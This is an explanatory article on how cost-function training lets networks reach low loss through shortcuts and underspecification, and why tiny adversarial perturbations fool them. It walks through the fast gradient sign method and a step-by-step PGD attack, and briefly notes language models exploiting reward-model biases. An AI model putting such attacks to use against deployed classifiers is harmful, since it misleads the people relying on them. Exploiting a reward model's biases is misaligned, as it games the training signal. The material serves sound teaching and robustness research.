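# Why neural networks trained on a cost function need not learn a faithful model of their task, and why small input changes can fool them

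## What does minimising a cost function make a network learn?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and produces another list, such as a probability for each kind of object the photograph might show. Instead of writing the rule that connects the two, engineers collect examples with known answers and define a cost function, or loss, that measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. They then adjust the settings until the average loss over the examples is small.

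The method works well enough that computers now recognise photographs of cats with ease, although no programmer ever isolated the essence of "catness" (Quanta Magazine, *How Can AI ID a Cat?*, 2025). But in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described networks that did excellently on ordinary test images and then misclassified, with high confidence, slightly altered copies that a person could not tell from the originals. They took this as a sign that the networks "are not learning the true underlying concepts", and compared them to a Potemkin village, a row of painted fronts with nothing behind.

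That inference conflates two claims that need separate evidence: that the network lacks a faithful model of its task, and that small changes to its input can fool it. Both depend on what a low cost requires of the network.

### From pixels to a cost

A computer represents a picture as a list of numbers. In *The Elegant Math of Machine Learning*, the science writer Ananthaswamy uses the example of a greyscale photograph of a cat, 100 pixels by 100. Each pixel holds a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), so the photograph is a list of 10,000 numbers, or a single point in a 10,000-dimensional space. A slight change to a few pixels moves the point a short distance. A classifier divides this space into regions and labels each picture by the region its point falls in.

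*Gradient descent, how neural networks learn*, a lesson from the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, describes a small network that reads handwritten digits. The input is an image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. These feed a layer of 16 units, then another layer of 16, then ten output units, one per digit. Each unit multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. The network therefore has 784 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 × 10 = 12,960 weights and 42 biases, or 13,002 adjustable settings. These settings completely determine the network's function, which returns an answer for any image, including one of pure static.

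A classifier's output units produce raw scores (logits), which the softmax function turns into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. In an example from *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, scores of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 for cat, chicken and dog become 21%, 69% and 10%.

The usual cost for classification is the cross-entropy. For one example it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network put on the right class. For a training set it is the average:

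C(w) = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Here w stands for all the weights and biases, n for the number of examples, and pᵢ for the probability on the right class of example i. Suppose a network gives the right class 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 on three images. The losses are 0.105, 0.223 and 0.511, and their mean is 0.280. If the right class has the highest probability each time, all three answers are already correct, but the cost can still fall. Raising the 0.6 to 0.9 would lower the mean to 0.145. A confident mistake has a much larger loss, such as 4.605 for an image with only 0.01 on the right class.

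Training lowers C by gradient descent. The weights start at random values, and the first answers are useless. A program then computes the gradient, which records how much C would change for a tiny change in each of the 13,002 settings, and moves every setting a small step in the direction that reduces C:

new w = old w − η × gradient of C

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The program takes many steps, usually computing each one from a small batch of examples. 3Blue1Brown compares the process to a ball rolling downhill, and notes that the valley it ends up in depends on where it started and need not be the lowest.

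For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the scores is the predicted probabilities minus the observed answer. If the picture above really shows a chicken, the gradient is (0.21, −0.31, 0.10), so a step downhill raises the chicken score and lowers the other two. Training changes the weights only to reduce differences like these, regardless of how the network arrived at 69% or what it would answer on pictures outside the training set. Standard training consists only of this procedure, which lowers the average cost on unaltered examples and does not account for an adversary.

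### What a low cost guarantees

With unlimited data, cross-entropy is lowest only when the network outputs the true probabilities. If a blurry photograph is 60% likely to show a shirt and 40% likely to show a T-shirt, a network that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 has an average cost of 0.673 on such pictures, while one that outputs an overconfident 0.9 and 0.1 has an average cost of 0.984. Statisticians call a cost with this property strictly proper, and *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) treats cross-entropy as the canonical case.

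*Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) gives the conditions for this guarantee. The family of functions the network can represent must contain the ideal one, and training must reach the global minimum. Even then, the network's output is guaranteed to match the true probabilities at a given point only if the training distribution (the source of the examples) has positive density there, and if the network's function and the true probability function are both continuous there. In regions where examples never occur, the network's output does not affect the cost.

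Real training sets are finite, so a large enough network could memorise one. Engineers therefore hold back a test set. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* calculates that 10,000 fresh examples are enough to estimate a classifier's error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, or about 15,000 on a stricter calculation that does not rely on large-sample approximations. The estimate is sound as long as nobody used the test set to choose the classifier. Researchers who share popular benchmarks often do not follow this rule strictly.

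Test accuracy is a good estimate of the share of right answers a network will give on new examples from the same source. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) expresses the target of learning as an expected risk, which is the average cost over all pairs of input and answer, weighted by each pair's probability under the training distribution. The theorems that link training error to this average assume that every example, old or new, is drawn independently from that distribution. When this assumption fails, the theorems no longer apply. The paper gives the example of a system that normally recognises cows but may miss one standing on a beach. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gives a more extreme example, in which a cat-and-dog classifier is shown a fish.

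Accuracy weights each kind of image by how often it occurs, and this matters even when the test images come from the same source as the training images. If one kind of image turns up once in a million draws, a test set of 10,000 will almost certainly contain none, and a network that got every one of them wrong would lose only 0.0001 of a percentage point of accuracy. Most possible images are far rarer. With 256 grey levels, 784 pixels allow about 10^1888 different pictures, nearly all of which look like static. In practice, no camera would produce the image made by adding a tiny, deliberately chosen change to each pixel of a photograph. A network can therefore score 99% on its test set even if every test image has a nearly identical version that the network misclassifies.

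### Three things "a model of the problem" can mean

Has a network with a low cost learned its problem? People who disagree about this often mean different things by the question.

In the weakest sense, a model of a task only predicts answers from inputs. It gives p(y | x), the probability of the label y given the image x. All the guarantees above concern models of this kind.

A model of the inputs is more ambitious. It describes how the images themselves arise, for instance through p(x | y), the probability of a particular image given that it shows a cat. Such a model could produce new pictures of cats, and a well-fitted one should give static a very low probability. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, build classifiers out of models of this kind. They argue that an ordinary classifier can reach a low cost with a few convenient features, whereas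 theirs has to account for the whole image. The algebra shows what the ordinary cost leaves out. The probability of an image together with its label splits in two:

log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x)

Cross-entropy on labels scores log p(y | x) alone. How probable the image is never enters.

Whether a network that learns to predict also learns a model of its inputs depends on the task. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it, and that token then becomes part of the input for the next prediction. The log-probability of a whole text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Li and colleagues use this identity for their text classifiers. Minimising cross-entropy on next tokens therefore trains a model of the text, though not necessarily a model of what the text describes.

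A model of the mechanism represents what causes what, and it stays accurate when conditions change. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen use two genes to show how it differs from a model that captures only correlations. The two genes' activity correlates equally strongly with a bodily trait, so both genes predict it equally well. Gene A causes the trait, whereas gene B only shares a common cause with it. Switching off gene A therefore reduces the trait, but switching off gene B leaves it unchanged.

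Suppose the measurements for the two genes were identical. The cost depends only on the data and the network's outputs, so any given network would have the same cost in both cases, and minimising that cost could not reveal which gene was the cause. More data of the same kind would not help. Identifying the cause would take data from an experiment or an outside assumption.

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) argue in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that a statistical model only has to capture associations, and that it predicts accurately only while the experimental conditions stay the same. The number of storks predicts the number of births in Europe reasonably well, but would stop doing so if someone imported storks. The paper adds that an advantage of statistical models is that they can often be learned from passive observation, while a human usually has to write down the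 differential equations of a physical theory.

The phrase "model of the problem", without qualification, is best kept for an internal representation of how a task's inputs and answers come about, one that stays correct when conditions change. The usual classification cost only requires a network to predict the answers.

Minimising the cost does not rule out richer models, however. A network that represented the mechanism correctly could work out the right probabilities from it, and its cost would then be as low as any other network's. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) shows that an ordinary classifier can also hold a model of its inputs. Adding the same constant to every score does not change the softmax probabilities, so 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 give the same probabilities as 101.0, 102.2 and 100.3, and the classification cost does not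 constrain the overall level of the scores. Grathwohl and colleagues used that level to encode how probable the image is, and added a term to the training objective to make the encoding accurate. The resulting network classified 92.9% of test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and could also generate new images. A comparable network that only classified reached 95.8%. One set of weights can therefore do both jobs, but training it to do so took an extra term in the objective.

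Good predictions alone do not show which kind of model a network contains. Ananthaswamy trained a small network on a decade of simulated planetary positions, and it learned to predict later ones. Kepler derived laws of planetary motion from far less data, but Ananthaswamy could not say whether his network had learned anything resembling those laws. To find out, one has to look inside the network or test it under different conditions.

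### Small changes and how to measure them

The change of conditions can be as large as showing a cow on a beach or as small as shifting pixel values by a few grey levels. A perturbation is a change added to an input, and here it is small enough to leave the right answer unchanged. If x is the list of an image's pixel values and δ (delta) is the list of changes to them, the perturbed image is x + δ.

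Researchers measure the size of δ in two main ways. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest size allowed.

The most common budget is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of networks by their resistance to perturbation, uses it for CIFAR-10 and uses 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 lets each value move by up to eight of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, about 3% of the range. On the 0 to 255 scale, a mid-grey of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136.

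Their L2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which restricts the overall size of the change rather than the change to each value. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and moving every one of them by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74, well over the limit. A change within the limit can move every value by only about 2.3/255, or a single value by half its range.

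These figures are conventions that Croce and colleagues took from earlier work, where researchers had chosen them so that the true label should stay the same. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors can spot the altered images almost perfectly. The objection is fair if the concern is a real attacker who wants to go unnoticed. It matters less for what the network has learned, since a picture of a ship with detectable noise is still a picture of a ship. Goodfellow and colleagues had started from a stricter standard. An 8-bit image discards detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to smaller changes.

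An adversarial example is an input deliberately perturbed to make the network answer wrongly. Finding the perturbation usually involves the same gradient calculation as training, but with respect to the pixels instead of the weights.

Whether an adversarial example exists near a given image depends on where the decision boundary lies, which is the surface in input space where the classifier's answer switches from one class to another. With two classes, the boundary is the set of inputs for which the network gives each class a probability of one half. With more classes, Panahi and colleagues define it as the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest probability. A correctly classified image has an adversarial example within the budget if some point within ε of it is on the wrong side of the boundary.

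Cross-entropy does not measure how far an input can move before the network's confidence in the correct label falls. Suppose two networks both give a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.9 for "cat". In one, the probability drops to 0.5 only after the image has changed by an L2 distance of 5; in the other, it does so after 0.05. The loss on the photograph is 0.105 for both. The cost would distinguish the networks only if the training distribution often produced images that differ from the photograph by amounts between those two distances, and it hardly ever does.

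Robust accuracy does reflect the difference. It is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest perturbation found within the budget. If a network gets 95 of 100 test images right, and a search finds adversarial examples for 60 of those 95, its robust accuracy is at most 35%, because the search may have missed adversarial examples for the other 35. Croce and colleagues note that the exact figure is generally infeasible to compute, so published figures are upper bounds, and weak searches have often made networks look more robust than they were. The top CIFAR-10 entry they list, a network trained specifically to withstand perturbations, classified 92.23% of unaltered images correctly and 66.56% under the best attacks known at the time.

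Standard training minimises the average loss at x. Training for robustness would minimise the average of the largest loss at x + δ, over every δ within the budget. The only difference is this maximum, which the standard cost lacks. Goodfellow and colleagues remark that ordinary supervised training "does not specify that the chosen function be resistant to adversarial examples".

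## How can a network reach a low cost without a faithful model of its task?

A feature is any quantity a network can compute from its input and use to predict the answer, such as the colour of the ground in a photograph or the outline of an animal. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training distribution but is not what the task is about, so it fails elsewhere. Grass is a shortcut for recognising cows, and a network that relies on it may miss a cow on a beach.

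Standard training can produce such a network for two reasons. Sometimes the shortcut lowers the cost, so the network with the lowest possible cost on the training distribution has to use it. In other cases, many unfaithful networks have the same cost as a faithful one, so minimising the cost does not select the faithful one.

### When the lowest cost requires a shortcut

Suppose half the photographs in a training set show cows and half show camels. The background (grass for cows, sand for camels) matches the animal in 95% of the photographs. The shape the network detects matches the animal in only 90%, because some animals are distant or half hidden. Among photographs of the same kind of animal, errors in one cue are independent of errors in the other.

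A network that uses only the background does best by assigning a probability of 0.95 to the animal that the background suggests. Its average cost is then −(0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05) = 0.199 nats, the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms. The same calculation for a network that uses only shape gives 0.325 nats.

The best predictor uses both cues and multiplies their odds. The background gives odds of 19 to 1 and the shape only 9 to 1, so the shape can change the network's confidence but never its answer. When the cues agree, the combined odds are 171 to 1, or a probability of 0.994. When they disagree, the odds are 19 to 9 in favour of the animal that the background suggests, so a clearly visible cow on sand gets a probability of 0.68 for "camel".

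If the network then moves to a zoo, where the background has nothing to do with the animal, the results are very different:

| Cues used | Cost in training | Accuracy in training | Cost at the zoo | Accuracy at the zoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 0.199 | 95% | 1.52 | 50% |
| Shape only | 0.325 | 90% | 0.325 | 90% |
| Both, combined optimally | 0.119 | 95% | 0.79 | 50% |

At the zoo, even the optimal combination does worse than a predictor that always answers 0.5, which has a cost of 0.693. As with the two genes, more data of the same kind would not help. If training began with the network that judges by shape, gradient descent would move it towards judging by the background.

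In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this a structural failure and cite a medical case. A network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on ink marks that surgeons had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The surgeons may have known things the images did not show, in which case the most accurate network for those images had to use the marks, even though a new patient's photograph would have none.

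The argument depends on shape being an imperfect cue. If shape identified the animal every time, the best predictor could ignore the background. D'Amour and colleagues point out that in many perception tasks, the object itself does contain enough information to determine the label.

### When many networks reach the same cost

Now suppose that every animal's shape is clear, every cow stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A network can then bring the cost close to zero by judging either shape or background. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These networks may behave differently on data from other distributions.

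A standard model of epidemics illustrates the problem. Its two settings are β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the average number of days they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. Setting β to 0.3 and D to 10 gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does setting β to 0.7 and D to 2. Both pairs fit the early data equally, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 5% with the second.

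To look for the same ambiguity in large networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and other random choices. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

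The copies also disagreed with one another. On average, two copies gave different answers for 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in varied settings and positions. They disagreed on 24.5% of ImageNet photographs of the same classes, and on 16% of ImageNet as a whole.

If the training data had simply rewarded a shortcut, all 50 copies should have had the same defects, so the variation among them is evidence of underspecification. But the variation is small compared with the average copy's drop of 56 points, so most of the weakness was common to all of them. D'Amour and colleagues, however, call changing the seed a conservative probe, because it reaches only some of the networks that would score equally well.

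How much a network relies on a particular shortcut, such as linking professions to gender, can vary with the random seed used in training. "Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" describes 100 versions of the language model BERT, trained with different seeds to judge how similar two sentences are. Each version was tested on whether it scored "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and likewise for many other professions. The correlation between these results and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions, although they all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test.

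### Why training favours simple features

The 50 image classifiers ended up with much the same weakness, so gradient descent may tend towards a particular kind of solution. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, investigated this with features whose simplicity they could measure. They counted the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes by one feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if the feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, and six if the classes alternate in seven bands along the feature.

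Shah and colleagues trained four kinds of network on images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a vehicle in the bottom half. Images in one class always showed a zero and a car, and images in the other always showed a one and a truck. All four kinds learned to classify the images perfectly. When the researchers swapped the vehicles at random, the networks' outputs hardly changed. When they swapped the digits, the outputs no longer had any relation to the class. Yet a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy. A classifier that also modelled its inputs would have had to account for both halves.

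The digit was also slightly more reliable than the vehicle, which alone could explain the result. Shah and colleagues therefore built artificial data in which every feature predicted the class perfectly. Even when the data had 249 complex features and one simple one, the networks used only the simple one.

They then changed the simple feature so that it could predict only 95% of labels, while each complex feature still predicted 100%. The networks kept relying on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples. When they removed the simple feature, the same kind of network learned the complex features from the same number of examples and reached 100%. The shortcut therefore did not give the lowest cost on the training distribution here. Accuracy on the training examples was between 98% and nearly 100%. The networks had probably memorised many of the examples that the simple feature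 mislabelled, which left little error for further training to reduce.

Shah and colleagues proved a version of the effect for a network with one hidden layer. The training data had one simple feature, one three-band feature and many features of pure noise. After the first few training steps, the weights on the simple feature were far larger than those on the three-band feature, which had barely moved from their random starting values.

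Gradient descent learns the simple feature first. In the three-band feature, one class lies in the middle and the other on both sides, so on average neither a larger nor a smaller weight helps to separate them, and the first training steps barely change this feature's weights. Every example pushes the simple feature's weights in the same direction, so they grow immediately. Once they have made the error small, the gradient is small too, and the other weights stop changing.

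Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later defined the bias rigorously and in general terms, and showed that networks with one hidden layer have it. The evidence is less direct for real photographs. Shah and colleagues used constructed datasets and only conjecture that their conclusions hold more widely.

### Chest X-rays

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Developers had reported high accuracy, but many had taken their positive and negative images from separate collections. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this set-up with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections matched the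 diagnosis perfectly. No sign of disease in the lungs could be a better predictor, so a network could reach the lowest cost just by recognising which collection an image came from.

The networks did well on new images from the same two collections but lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. Simpler networks had the same problem, as did networks trained on a second dataset, whose positive and negative images came from the same region of Spain.

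DeGrave and colleagues edited the images to find out which cues mattered. Radiographs carry a small letter that marks the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the collections. Swapping the markers of a positive and a negative image raised the predicted log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in positive images, also raised the odds.

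The networks probably used some real signs of disease. A separate network, trained to make negative images look positive, changed the opacity of the lungs as well as the markers and borders, so the images contained medical information. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that this information accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. Testing at another hospital may not reveal the full problem, because some shortcuts also work there. For instance, the patient's position differed between positive and negative images in both datasets.

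Better data collection can remove at least some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports testing four COVID-19 X-ray datasets for telltale differences in sharpness and contrast. The tests found them in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in the other three, which medical professionals curated.

### Texture or shape?

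It is harder to tell which features a network uses in ordinary photographs. In an influential paper, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) proposed that convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which process an image through small local filters, rely more on texture than on shape. They made images in which the two conflict, such as a cat's shape with the texture of elephant skin, and counted how often people and networks named the shape or the texture. Among answers that matched one of the two, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 22.1%.

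The training data seemed to cause this preference for texture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The same architecture trained on these images chose shape over texture 81% of the time. They also tested a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how the patches fitted together. The right label was among its top five guesses 70% of the time on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10% of the time on the repainted version. A network can therefore score well on ImageNet by using local detail, without recognising whole objects.

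Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the "texture" in the conflict images included colour and pieces of outline, and covered the background as well as the object. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. They cut images into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, and smoothed images to reduce texture.

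| | Large pieces shuffled (3 × 3 grid) | Small pieces shuffled (6 × 6 grid) | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% |

They conclude that the older networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, and that better training greatly reduces this dependence. However, the comparison with texture is slightly uneven because, by their own measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. Networks for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture, and those for medical images relied more on colour.

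Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both methods. People often could not agree on what the texture was in the original conflict images. The score was also a ratio, so a network that recognised 8% of shapes and 2% of textures would get the same result as one that recognised 80% and 20%. Using clearer images that each showed a single cue, Kim and colleagues measured a texture preference of 0.49 for ResNet-50, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the old test.

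The general claim that CNNs are biased towards texture has therefore not held up well, but the narrower claim that a network can reach high accuracy on ImageNet without representing how an object's parts fit together has. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, using pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. In one pair, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. Two networks with the same basic architecture had nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet, 76.35% and 74.96%. The first, trained only on labels, recognised both pictures in 23.61% of the pairs, while the second, trained to match images with text, did so in 77.78%.

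### Shortcuts in current models

Models that combine vision and language learn from far more varied data than ImageNet, but they also take shortcuts. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 misleading associations from real test questions. In one, a person holds an umbrella in visible sunshine and the model answers that it is raining. All 15 models they tested did worse than random guessing on the original questions, but this exaggerates the problem because they chose those questions from the errors of one model, GPT-4o. OpenAI's o3 provides a fairer comparison because they didn't use it to select any questions. It answered 85% of ordinary questions correctly, but only 50% of questions about newly generated images that contained the misleading cue.

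Training one smaller model on such images raised its accuracy from 35% to 78% on associations it had not seen before. But its overall performance fell by 14%, which suggests that the shortcuts had been useful on ordinary questions, as we would expect from the cow and camel example. All of these models are more than a year old, so their scores are weak evidence of how often the best current models make the same mistakes.

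In medical tests, a model can use the wording of a question as a shortcut. *MedQA-MM* (2026) lists several such cues, including a suspiciously specific answer option. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 80.89% on image-based questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 67.56% without the images. A written case history can legitimately point to a diagnosis, so this result alone does not prove that the model took a shortcut.

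Showing a model the wrong image is a stricter test. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) did this to four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, with 60 Italian questions that required looking at the image. Their accuracy fell by 2.4 to 27.9 percentage points, so the content of the image made almost no difference to the accuracy of the least affected model.

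Text-only models also learn shortcuts. Shaib (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, found that language models learn to associate certain sentence structures with certain subjects, and that this association can override a question's meaning. The effect appeared in models including GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick. Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, often favour long or confident answers over better ones. *DynaCF* (2026) warns that training a language model to maximise these scores can amplify the bias.

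### What shortcuts share with adversarial examples

Shortcuts and adversarial examples can both exist because the cost depends only on a network's answers to inputs from the training distribution. Relying on too few features can also make a network easier to fool with a small perturbation. Suppose 50 features each identify the class, and a network averages the evidence from all of them. To reverse the answer, a perturbation has to change a large share of the 50, so its L2 length must be roughly √50, or seven, times the length needed to reverse one feature. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained used only the simplest feature, and over 99% of the size of the perturbations that fooled them was in that feature. In the images of digits and vehicles, changing a few pixels of the digit was enough to fool the network.

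A shortcut usually fails because of a change that anyone can see, such as a new background or a different marker on an X-ray, and the change can happen by accident. An adversarial perturbation is too small to alter what a person sees, and someone has to search for it. It may exploit a non-robust feature, which is a pattern that predicts the label but that people do not notice, or a peculiarity of one network. For example, D'Amour and colleagues showed mathematically that, in a simplified type of network, they could choose a small shift of the inputs that tripled one network's error but had very little effect on others that were just as accurate.

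Adversarial training, which uses worst-case perturbed examples, makes networks harder to fool with small changes, but it need not give them a more faithful model of their task. Kim and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on the preference for shape or texture across 12 networks, and Doshi and colleagues found that it did not improve recognition of how an object's parts fit together. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, adversarially trained networks became somewhat more robust by combining several simple features, but they still ignored all the complex ones.

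## How can a change too small to notice overturn the answer?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered adversarial examples in deep networks by searching for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they used a standard optimisation program to reduce both the size of the change and the value of the cost function for the chosen wrong label.

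The search succeeded for every image and every network tested. The changes it found made AlexNet, an early deep network for classifying ImageNet photographs, label a random selection of pictures as ostriches. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest.

Simpler classifiers fail in a similar way. Also in 2013, Biggio and colleagues used gradients to evade support vector machines, including some that screened PDF files for malware. A support vector machine separates two classes with as wide a gap as possible. Linear classifiers, the simplest of all, show most clearly how small changes add up.

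### Adding up thousands of nudges

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Suppose a positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "not a cat". The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into the probability of "cat". A CIFAR-10 image supplies 3,072 inputs, each between 0 and 1. Suppose also that every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02. If a photograph of a cat has a score of 1.0, the classifier's confidence in "cat" is 73%.

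If every input now changes by 8/255, or about 0.0314, in whichever direction lowers the score, inputs with a positive weight go down and inputs with a negative weight go up. Each change lowers the score by only 0.02 × 0.0314 = 0.00063, but all 3,072 changes together lower it by 1.93. The score falls to −0.93, and the confidence falls from 73% to 28%. Changes of just over 4/255 would have been enough to bring the confidence down to 50%.

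If a coin toss decides the direction of each nudge instead, about half of them raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel out. The sum of n random signs is typically about √n, which is 55 for 3,072 inputs. The score therefore moves by about 0.035, 55 times less than before, and the confidence stays between roughly 72% and 74%. The chance that random nudges of this size change the answer is below 1 in 10^179. For random nudges to typically move the score by 1.0, each would have to be about 230/255, nearly the full range of a pixel.

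In general, with a budget of ε per input, the largest possible change in the score is

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Each input can contribute at most ε times the size of its weight, and it contributes exactly that much when its nudge has the right sign. If the signs are random, the nudges together typically change the score by only ε × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²).

Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this arithmetic. The change to each pixel is limited, but the combined effect can grow with the number of pixels. A linear classifier they trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of them. Changing every pixel by a quarter of its range, in the direction worst for the classifier, raised the error to 99%. A change that large is visible, although people can still read the digits.

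### Applying the rule to a network

A deep network does not have one fixed weight per pixel. For any particular image, though, the gradient of the cost with respect to the input can take the place of the weights. If g₁ to gₙ are the gradient's entries, one for each pixel value, then for a small perturbation δ

C(x + δ) ≈ C(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The right-hand side is linear in δ, so the same rule applies. The perturbation that raises it most changes every pixel by ε, in the direction given by the sign of that pixel's gradient:

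δ = ε × sign(gradient of C with respect to x)

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient calculation. In their best-known example, they applied it to a photograph of a panda with an ε of 0.007, which matches the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record. The altered photograph looked the same, but GoogLeNet, a deep network trained on ImageNet, classified it as a gibbon.

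The method also works on whole test sets. With ε at a quarter of the pixel range, a deep network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%. A linear classifier for the same ten digits got 99.9% wrong, with an average confidence of 79.3%.

The formula is accurate only for tiny changes, but it still works over larger steps because deep networks consist mostly of linear operations. A common nonlinear unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so a network of such units is exactly linear within each of many regions of input space. Engineers favour units like this because they make training easier. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a 4 further along the gradient-sign direction, the class scores followed nearly straight lines, and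 the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε.

This counts against an earlier suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples might occupy extremely rare pockets yet lie close to almost every image, just as rational numbers lie arbitrarily close to every real number. A single crude step would hardly ever land in such a pocket.

One step can still fail, because the gradient changes as the image moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard search, takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient before each one. With a budget of 8/255 per pixel, a typical version works as follows:

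1. Start from the original image plus a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the cost with respect to the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by 2/255 in the direction given by the sign of its gradient.
4. Move any value that is now more than 8/255 from its original back to that limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, perhaps 20 times.

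For an L2 budget, each update follows the gradient itself instead of its signs, and the projection (step 4) shrinks the whole perturbation if its length exceeds the budget. Researchers often run the search from several random starting points and count the image as misclassified if any run succeeds.

### Why random noise misses the problem

Szegedy and colleagues tested the stability of neural networks by adding random noise to images of handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Perturbations chosen to fool a particular network reduced its accuracy to 0%, with a standard deviation of only about 0.06.

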